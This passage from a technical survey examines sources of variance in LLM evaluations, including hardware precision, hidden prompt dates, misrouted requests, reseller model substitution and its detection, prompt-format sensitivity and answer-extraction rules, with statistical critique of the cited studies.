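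Hosted services can vary much more. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The models' answers varied less than their wording. When GPT-4o was given 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, it didn't repeat the same text in all ten runs for any question, but it chose the same answer every time for half of them.

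Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between "best possible" accuracy, which counts a question as right if the model got it right in any run, and "worst possible" accuracy, which counts it only if the model got it right in every run. No run scored that high or that low. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the two figures were 75% and 3%, so the model got 72 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. If it had answered each of those 72 by an independent coin toss, the best and worst of ten runs would have differed by about 13 points on average. Differences of up to 15 points therefore don't indicate that many answers became right or wrong together.

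They did report that the scores from 20 further runs were far from normally distributed, which could mean the runs fall into hidden groups. But 20 scores can't produce the reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹, when compared with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as the scores. The test probably used a different normal distribution.

The services did not reveal how they ran the models, so Atil and colleagues could only guess why the answers varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without serving optimisations, its answers were the same every time. That fits with batching or caching causing the variation, but the hosted services may have differed from their setup in other ways.

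### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on hardware they controlled. They used twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations for two of the models. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and FP16 is a 16-bit format with more precision than BF16.

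| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 points | 0.34 points | 0.13 points |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers, so rounding has more chances to change a token. In BF16, the length of its answers to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. Scores also vary more because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. But even if every problem had been an independent coin toss, the expected standard deviation would have been only 9.1 points. Some configurations may have raised or lowered accuracy on many problems together, or the observed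 standard deviation may be an unusually large result among many.

FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation.

They also argue that rounding adds variance when evaluators sample at a temperature above 0, but their data support this less well. At temperature 0.7, with 16 runs per configuration, the DeepSeek model's average AIME score had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the order reversed, with 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. If the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the 30 problems were 0.1, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64.

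Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a standard deviation of exactly zero in FP32, even with 64 runs per configuration. The configurations almost certainly used the same seeds, and FP32 was precise enough to reproduce the same draws. In BF16, rounding would make runs with the same seed diverge, so much of the "extra" variance may be ordinary sampling variance that the shared seeds had suppressed in FP32. At temperature 1, a change of 0.06 in the margin between two equally likely tokens only moves their probabilities to about 51.6% and 48.4%, but at temperature 0 it can decide which token the model always picks.

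Numerical differences can also cause a constant bias. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models in several serving programs, one request at a time at temperature 0, with twelve seeds each. Qwen3 4B scored 38.89% in llama.cpp and 34.85% in SGLang on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The difference is eight questions, and each program gave the same score with all twelve seeds.

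The largest gaps that Pape and colleagues found, up to 16.6 points, came mainly from hidden default settings rather than rounding. Turning off prefix caching, one of the numerical causes, raised one model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in one program and lowered it by 0.51 in another. No single optimisation consistently helped or hurt, as we would expect if rounding changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, more or less at random. If 30 answers changed at random, a net change of seven questions, or 3.5 points, would not be unusual.

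*Attention to Detail* (2026) found that the choice of attention kernel and prefix caching in vLLM could shift accuracy as much as switching to a model of a different size. It recommends reporting the full configuration of the serving software, but few papers do. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally but provided no code, and only 36% of them named the serving software.

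### Background temperature

Evaluators who use a hosted service can't inspect its batches or caches, but they can measure how much its answers vary. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose to express this variation as a temperature. Let I be the serving environment, which includes batch size, load, hardware and precision. The equivalent temperature T_n(I) is the temperature at which an ideal system, free of such effects, would vary as much as the real one does at temperature 0. The *background temperature* is its average over environments:

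T_bg = E_I[T_n(I)]

No ideal system exists, so they use a small model on their own hardware as a reference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the reference model each of 200 questions 32 times at each of many temperatures, with answers of at most 32 tokens.
2. For each question and temperature, find the share of answers that match the most common one.
3. Ask the hosted model the same questions 100 times each at temperature 0, and calculate the same shares.
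4. Choose the reference temperature whose distribution of shares is closest to the hosted model's. Messina and Scotta measure closeness by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

They did this with two reference models and averaged the results. For all models except GPT-4.1-nano they used only 30 of the questions.

| Hosted model | Estimate with SmolLM3-3B | Estimate with Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
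|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for GPT-4.1-nano doubles with a different reference model, because models differ in how much their answers vary at a given temperature. Messina and Scotta suggest averaging over more reference models, which would make the estimate more stable but still dependent on the choice of models.

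The 32-token limit is a more serious problem. The thousand answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, so this procedure would have given that system a background temperature of zero on that prompt. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's background temperature of zero shows that its short answers were stable, but a long chain of reasoning could still vary.

Messina and Scotta also suggest that one model's small lead over another may be noise if the background temperature exceeds that lead. But a temperature of 0.075 and a lead of two percentage points are in different units. To compare them, the evaluator would have to find out how much scores on that benchmark vary at that temperature.

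A single number also doesn't show how long each condition lasts. Suppose one service changes its batch size with every request, while another uses small batches all night and large ones all day. If an evaluator spreads the repeated questions over a full day, both services could have the same background temperature, but only the second could have night and day scores that differ by a fixed amount. Estimating T_n(I) separately for each hour, region or type of hardware, as Messina and Scotta also propose, would keep some of this information. But two environments could still have the same equivalent temperature and different average scores, so the evaluator would need to compare the scores as well.

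## Checking for hidden prompt text, changed settings and misrouted requests

A model often receives more text than the evaluator sent. Many services put a *system prompt*, a block of instructions and background facts, before the user's message. Some system prompts include the current date so that the model can answer questions about time. These prompts change daily, and an evaluator who saves only their own messages has no record of them.

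### The effect of the date

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, changing only the date in the system prompt. They ran each model on each dataset 365 times, with dates spanning 2024. They used a language model to check that none of the questions depended on the date. When the date stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical answers.

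| Test | Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1.46 points | 2.53 points |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 2.30 points | 3.51 points |
| GPQA | Difficult science, multiple choice | 3.80 points | 6.06 points |
| HumanEval | Programming | 4.81 points | 7.32 points |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 7.75 points | 14.42 points |

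The sixth dataset tested translation from English. Scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, differed by up to 2.84 points. Rankings also changed. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next came first and Llama 3.1 70B fifth when the date was set to 26 June, but GPT-OSS 120B came first and Llama third when it was set to 27 June.

The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of dates tried. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two dates, 2.7 for seven and almost 6 for 365. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.11 points, but the standard deviation was only about 0.5, so two evaluators testing it on two random dates would differ by about 0.6 points on average.

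Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the date with other conditions for this model and test. They report each standard deviation as a percentage of the average score, which was about 67%. In points, the results are:

| What changed | Number of settings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 365 | 0.52 points |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.52 points |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.50 points |
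| Batch size | 8 | 0.41 points |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.35 points |
| Type of GPU | 3 | 0.32 points |

The data can't support the conclusion that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware, or any other ranking of these conditions. With only three settings, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. It is safer to conclude that all six conditions have effects of similar size, perhaps because each changes answers to questions on which the model was nearly undecided. Llama gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on questions where its answer changed with the date, compared with 84% on the others.

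The paper lists 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K questions, but the runs may also have used fewer. Most MMLU gaps are whole multiples of 1/285 and most GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests about 285 and 132 questions. With 285 questions, Llama's gap of 2.11 points is a difference of six questions. If the date affects each answer independently, the standard deviation on the full MMLU would be about one-seventh as large, or less than 0.1 points.

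Sampling may also explain the larger gaps on written answers. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling. For the written answers, they used each model's default temperature and a fixed seed. As with the rounding differences described earlier, once one word changes, the rest of the answer is in effect a new sample, even with the same seed. Changing the date therefore works much like changing the seed at any temperature above 0.

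Ordinary sampling could produce gaps this large. If a model got 12 of 132 questions right half the time and its results on the rest never changed, the best and worst of 365 runs would differ by about 7.7 points, which is the average gap on GSM8K. The same problem affects the finding that the date matters more when the model reasons step by step before answering a multiple-choice question. Running 365 seeds with the date fixed would show how much of the variation is due to the date.

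### Reproducible but unpredictive

No date was consistently better. On the multiple-choice tests, a date that raised a model's score on one test was no more likely than chance to raise its score on another test, or to raise another model's score on the same test. Pairs of scores were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Recording the date therefore makes a result reproducible but doesn't help to predict the next one. Someone who enters 26 June into the same template, on the same system, will get the same score, but will learn nothing about the score on 27 June, or about another model's score on 26 June. The same is true of a seed, but evaluators usually change the seed between runs. Runs made on the same day all share a date, so ten of them won't reveal how scores vary between dates.

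Some models did drift over the year on some tests. Over the 27 combinations of model and test, the correlation between score and time of year had a median of 0.02 but ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With 365 unrelated scores, a correlation beyond ±0.2 would be very unlikely. The drifts had no common direction, which gives little support to the popular claim that models work less in December.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend either removing the date from the template or fixing and reporting it. Without a date, every model's multiple-choice score was within the range it had shown over the year. Like other forms of pinning, a fixed date can leave a constant bias, so an evaluator who controls the template could instead average over several arbitrary dates. For Llama on MMLU, averaging over ten dates would reduce the standard deviation from 0.52 to 0.17 points.

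### Finding hidden text from outside

Evaluators can't set the date on a hosted service that inserts its own into the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran three multiple-choice tests on GPT-5.1 twice a day from 3 to 9 December 2025, at temperature 0, with reasoning off and an empty system prompt. Each test's two scores from the same day were identical in all 21 pairs, but scores differed between days, by up to 4 points on GPQA.

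The identical pairs make it unlikely that batching or another condition that changes from run to run caused the differences between days. They don't rule out another cause that lasted a whole day, such as a new server configuration. Running the test shortly before and after midnight, on several nights, would better distinguish an effect of the date from such a cause.

The easiest way to find a hidden date in a prompt is to ask the model for the date. The default templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the date, while Qwen3's doesn't. But Qwen3 still gave the correct date when the researchers called it through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, with no system prompt and no internet access.

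Token counts can reveal other hidden text. Services report how many tokens each prompt contained, and for an open-weight model the evaluator can work out how many there should be. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AgentProv* for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, each of which is one provider's service for one model. On 44% of them, the reported count differed from the count expected under the official template. Nine consistently reported between 1 and 25 extra tokens, a sign of hidden text. Others reported too few tokens, or a number that varied between identical requests. This check would usually miss a changing date, because different dates tend to take the same number of tokens.

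### Misrouted requests

A provider may also send a request to the wrong server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Starting on 5 August, one of them sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers began to increase that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

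The routing was sticky, so follow-up requests were likely to go to the wrong server too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. The share was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's.

Anthropic introduced the other two bugs on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The other sometimes excluded the most probable token because of a mismatch in numerical precision and a compiler fault. Whether this second bug appeared depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

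Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Average scores can easily hide misrouting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that misrouting lowers the pass rate on affected requests by 20 points, and that the test's scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. The evaluator would need about 600 runs before the fault and 600 during it for the drop to equal two standard errors. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, and two runs before and two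 during would be enough. Someone with a server log could look for the 20-point difference directly by comparing misrouted requests with the rest.

Misrouting is more likely to affect agents because they send many requests per task. If an agent sends 50 requests and the provider routes each one independently, a misrouting rate of 0.8% gives the task a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. With sticky routing, fewer tasks reach a wrong server, but those that do keep returning to it. An evaluator would then see a few tasks fail badly while the rest looked normal.

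Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it plans to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

### Changed defaults and deleted reasoning

A similar problem arose in the spring of 2026, but this time the faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

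| Change | In effect | Affected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort, medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Those that used the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less, added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

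Effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort scored only slightly lower and was much faster.

The second change was meant to save users money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, so that there was less text to reprocess. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

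The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. In late March, one user might have had both of the first two problems and another neither. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three was active. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, one of which suppressed the deletion bug in most sessions. An ordinary benchmark could also easily miss that bug, because triggering it required leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it.

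The added instruction was to keep the text between the model's actions to 25 words and its final responses to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing before release. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called *ablation*. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

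Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it tried or how noisy they were, so the 3% drop could partly be chance, although finding the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Removing one line at a time suits this kind of fault because it leaves the rest of the prompt in place. Anthropic says that the instruction caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have shown nothing. The method can still miss a problem when two lines have the same effect, because the remaining line still causes it.

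None of this affected developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API. An evaluator who uses an agent program should therefore record the program's version as well as the model's, and set the effort level explicitly.

### Automatic routing between models

Some providers switch models deliberately. OpenAI may reroute requests to GPT-5.2 if its automatic systems identify them as apparent cybersecurity work, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, the model field in the response logs shows the switch, and repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that some higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to a less capable model, while others are blocked.

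Such routing could turn a security benchmark score into a mixture of two models' scores. If the filter always flags the same questions, the mixture is a constant bias. If the provider starts rerouting a whole account halfway through the evaluation, the score will drop for no visible reason. Requests may also be blocked. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes OpenAI as warning that the API may return an error when it detects suspicious activity, and a scoring program that doesn't check for errors would count that as a wrong answer.

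The same model name can also refer to different models for different customers. OpenAI notes that, for its restricted cybersecurity models, the model an alias refers to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

### Version identifiers and system fingerprints

An *alias* such as "gpt-5.1" points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, while a dated identifier such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" names one version. Evaluators should request the dated version and save the model name returned with each response. A dated version doesn't remove all variation, though, since the daily differences in GPT-5.1's scores appeared with "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13".

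OpenAI's API also returns a *system fingerprint*, which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration on its servers. If the fingerprint changes, the outputs may change too, even with the same seed. The fingerprint doesn't show which part of the combination changed.

A user who tried to track model updates by fingerprint complained in a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, that four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo returned one fingerprint three times and another once. A changed fingerprint is therefore a poor sign of a new model, since two configurations may be in use at the same time. But it can help explain variance. An evaluator who saves the fingerprint with every answer records state that would otherwise be missing, and can check whether pass rates differ between fingerprints.

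### Testing whether two endpoints give the same answers

Identifiers are reliable only if the provider is honest and its software works correctly, so evaluators can also run statistical tests on the answers themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the service with answers from a reference, which can be the published weights running on the evaluator's own computer or the same service at an earlier time.

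Their test measures how similar the answers are within each source and between the two. Let p and p′ be two answers from the reference to the same prompt, q and q′ two from the service, and k a similarity score based on the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic estimates

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 22, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 18. Before scaling, the MMD statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. Its expected value is zero if both sources have the same distribution. Repeatedly shuffling the labels "reference" and "service" among the answers and recomputing the statistic gives a p-value, as in the test for shared run offsets.

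The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, detecting a typical alteration about three times out of four. The alterations were watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and *quantization* (storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision.

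A significant result doesn't show how much the scores will change. On a programming test, the distance between two sources explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs had very different answers but similar accuracy because both were usually wrong.

An evaluator can use the same test to check for changes during a study by collecting answers to a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end. Where the service returns log probabilities, the one-token method described earlier is more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues compared the two on small alterations to five models. Given one comparison involving an altered model and one involving an unaltered model, their method would rank the altered one higher 92% of the time, and the test of Gao and colleagues would do so 67% of the time. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could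 reach returned log probabilities.

### What counts as a false alarm

Tests that compare text also react to hidden prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave five small models three system prompts without changing the models themselves. The prompts were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service and checks where that answer ranks among many reference answers. This test reported a difference in 8 of the 15 cases.

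Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose looking at the model's actions instead. They offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. This test raised only one false alarm in the 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

These are false alarms for someone checking whether the provider swapped the model, but an evaluator trying to explain why scores vary would want to know about a hidden prompt, because it can change the scores while the model stays the same. That evaluator might prefer the test that reacts to any change, and then use tool choices to judge whether the model itself has changed.

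Partial replacement is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it dilution, as when a provider sends a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describes a test for this in which the evaluator scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of surprise

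where the surprise of an answer is the sum of its tokens' negative log probabilities. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores average out to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest differences between providers, such as temperature and default prompts, which shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers with a z above 3. If there are more than any of a range of honest configurations would produce, it reports a substitution.

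When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. No endpoint serving the correct model had a false alarm rate above 7%. When the researchers calibrated the two text-comparison tests to tolerate the same legitimate differences, neither detected any substitution. In one setup, however, API-TAIL never detected a switch to the previous version of the same model, which an accidental rollback could cause. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, reached a 95% detection rate in simulations when at least 15% of requests went to another model.

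### Resellers and reasoning effort

Evaluators are least certain which model they are testing when they use unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Eleven appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method flagged correctly labelled endpoints 3% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

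One result shows that confirming a service runs the right model is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the fingerprinting method identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. If it was correct, something other than the choice of model lowered the score by about 47 points. A shared setting is one possibility, because 11 of the 17 services run on open-source redistribution software, mostly one program and its successor. The study couldn't establish the cause.

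A substitute can also score about the same as the original on some benchmarks. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on GPQA, so the swap would be hard to detect there, but they score 14.4% and 3.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Resellers can change the reasoning effort without changing the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test for this without a reference. They send the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort they paid for and once at a lower level, and record which answer is better. If the reseller lowers the first request to the level of the second, each is equally likely to win. After s wins for the higher effort in d pairs without a tie, the strength of the evidence is

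E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d−s) df

The auditor stops and certifies the service when E reaches 20. Seven wins in a row are enough, since they bring E to 31.9. A reseller that treats both requests alike has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks.

In audits of seven resellers, 20 of 89 combinations of service and model failed. Judging by the scores, nine used too little effort and eleven used more than the low-effort request asked for, which costs the customer more when the reseller charges by the token. An evaluator comparing effort levels through one of those eleven would find hardly any difference and might conclude that reasoning doesn't help. The test works only when extra effort improves the answers. The researchers could not use it on seven of the 27 models they tried, including GPT-6 Astra, for which low effort was enough even on the hardest problems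 in their set.

The same study reports that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87% on four dates about two weeks apart, and presents this as a sign that the service changes over time. But each audit of that model used only 28 to 38 pairs of requests, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 8 to 14 points between the best and worst of four dates, depending on how independent the three problems in each request are.

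## Checking prompt wording and scoring

When a score differs between two saved prompt wordings, the wording may have changed something else that nobody recorded. The model may have put its answer in a place the scoring program didn't check, interpreted an ambiguous question differently, favoured whichever option came first, or reasoned for less time, and only some of these are weaknesses of the model.

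### Formatting sensitivity in older and newer models

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 53 tasks, changing only the layout of the prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two formats of the same task.

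The typical effect was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten random formats. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so two researchers who each picked a format at random would differ by a little under 3 points on average. Random sampling of the model's answers did not contribute, because Sclar and colleagues ranked the valid answers by the probability the model gave them. When they instead checked whether the model's text began with the right answer, the gaps were larger.

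Newer models are still sensitive to some prompt changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They added noise to the words (typos, stray spaces, missing small words), padded the question with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, added material such as a persona, or paraphrased it. The table shows the largest drop in average accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points.

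| Model | Noise in the words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing hardly matters for most of these models. The noise is also harsher than anything an evaluator would deliberately write, since each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 2,400 of the noisiest questions and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. But noise can make a question harder to read without removing information, so part of the drop may be real difficulty.

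GPT-5 scored between 73.2% and 74.8% with the original wording and the three kinds of padding, but between 68.3% and 70.4% with ten of the other twelve changes. One of those ten only added spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by just 0.2 points. GPT-5 may tolerate extra characters around a question but not changes inside it, or the two groups of runs may have differed in some unrecorded setting. Repeating the original wording alongside the paraphrases would distinguish these explanations, but there was only one run per condition. For the same reason, Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate of the prompt's share of the variance as an upper bound. That estimate is about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

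### The answer-matching dispute

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Different prompt wordings change the form of a model's answer, and a rigid scoring rule may not recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, always taking the most probable token. They scored the answers first with conventional rules and then with a language model that compared each one with the reference.

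On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 points with the conventional method to 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open-weight models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. A scoring rule can therefore work as well as a judge if it accepts every correct form of an answer.

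The multiple-choice comparison changed what was scored as well as the scorer. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, whereas the judge scored text that the model had generated. *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows how the conventional method can fail. Three ways of testing one model on 1,000 MMLU questions gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1% because it used the probabilities of the answer letters at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put a letter.

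Other studies test the scorer alone by keeping the text fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also applied three extraction rules to the same stored answers to 1,319 mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign gave 54.6%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

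*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One model scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did. But among the eight affected models, the median gap between extraction rules was 1.3 points, so gaps that large are rare.

Matching errors can also reverse a comparison between models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen3 32B on MMLU when a pattern-matching rule extracted the answers, but lost when human raters or a language-model judge scored them. How often such a rule fails depends on the test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one failed to extract an answer from 5% of a small Llama 3 model's responses on a science test and from 47% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

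The strongest evidence against Hua and colleagues is Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop. Romanou and colleagues told every model to put its letter inside an answer tag and read only the tag, so differences in how models phrased their answers should not have affected the scores. Letting the model reason step by step reduced its average loss from word-level noise only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

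Some of their other results may still come from unreadable answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and the question was padded with quotation marks. Guessing would give roughly 20% to 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce a readable tag. On programming problems, models copied the noise into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8% on these problems. Code with such errors doesn't run, so it would be wrong to accept it under more lenient scoring.

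Wording still affected individual answers in Hua and colleagues' own data. Three students judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was always right or always wrong on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of those from GPQA. Average scores can stay steady because these changes cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, the result changed at least once for 14% of the sampled questions. If each wording changed answers independently at that rate across the full test of 1,172 questions, the standard deviation of the score would be between 0.3 and 0.6 points, which matches the 0.5 in the judge's scores. Better scoring can therefore remove a shared shift between wordings while many individual answers still change.

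### Option order

Reordering the options moves the right answer without changing the question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes asking a small model, Phi-3-mini, whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. The model answered A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orders, it gave "heat" a probability between 0.32 and 0.44, and the option at A between 0.56 and 0.68. Its preference for the first position outweighed its tendency to choose the right answer.

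Stronger models do this much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so average accuracy barely changed. The study attributes the changes to randomness rather than position. The roughly equal gains and losses can't establish this alone, because a model that favours position A would show the same pattern if the shuffle moved right answers into and out of that position equally often. Rerunning the test in the original order would show how many items change by chance.

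Reordering the answer options changes which letter stands for each option, so scoring by letter can mismeasure consistency. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary et al., 2026) measured how often a model gave its most common answer to a question across variants of the prompt. The average was 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.41 for changes in option order. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers translated the letters back into the options they stood for. If they didn't, a model would score lower for choosing the same option under different letters, and would get a perfect score by always answering A.

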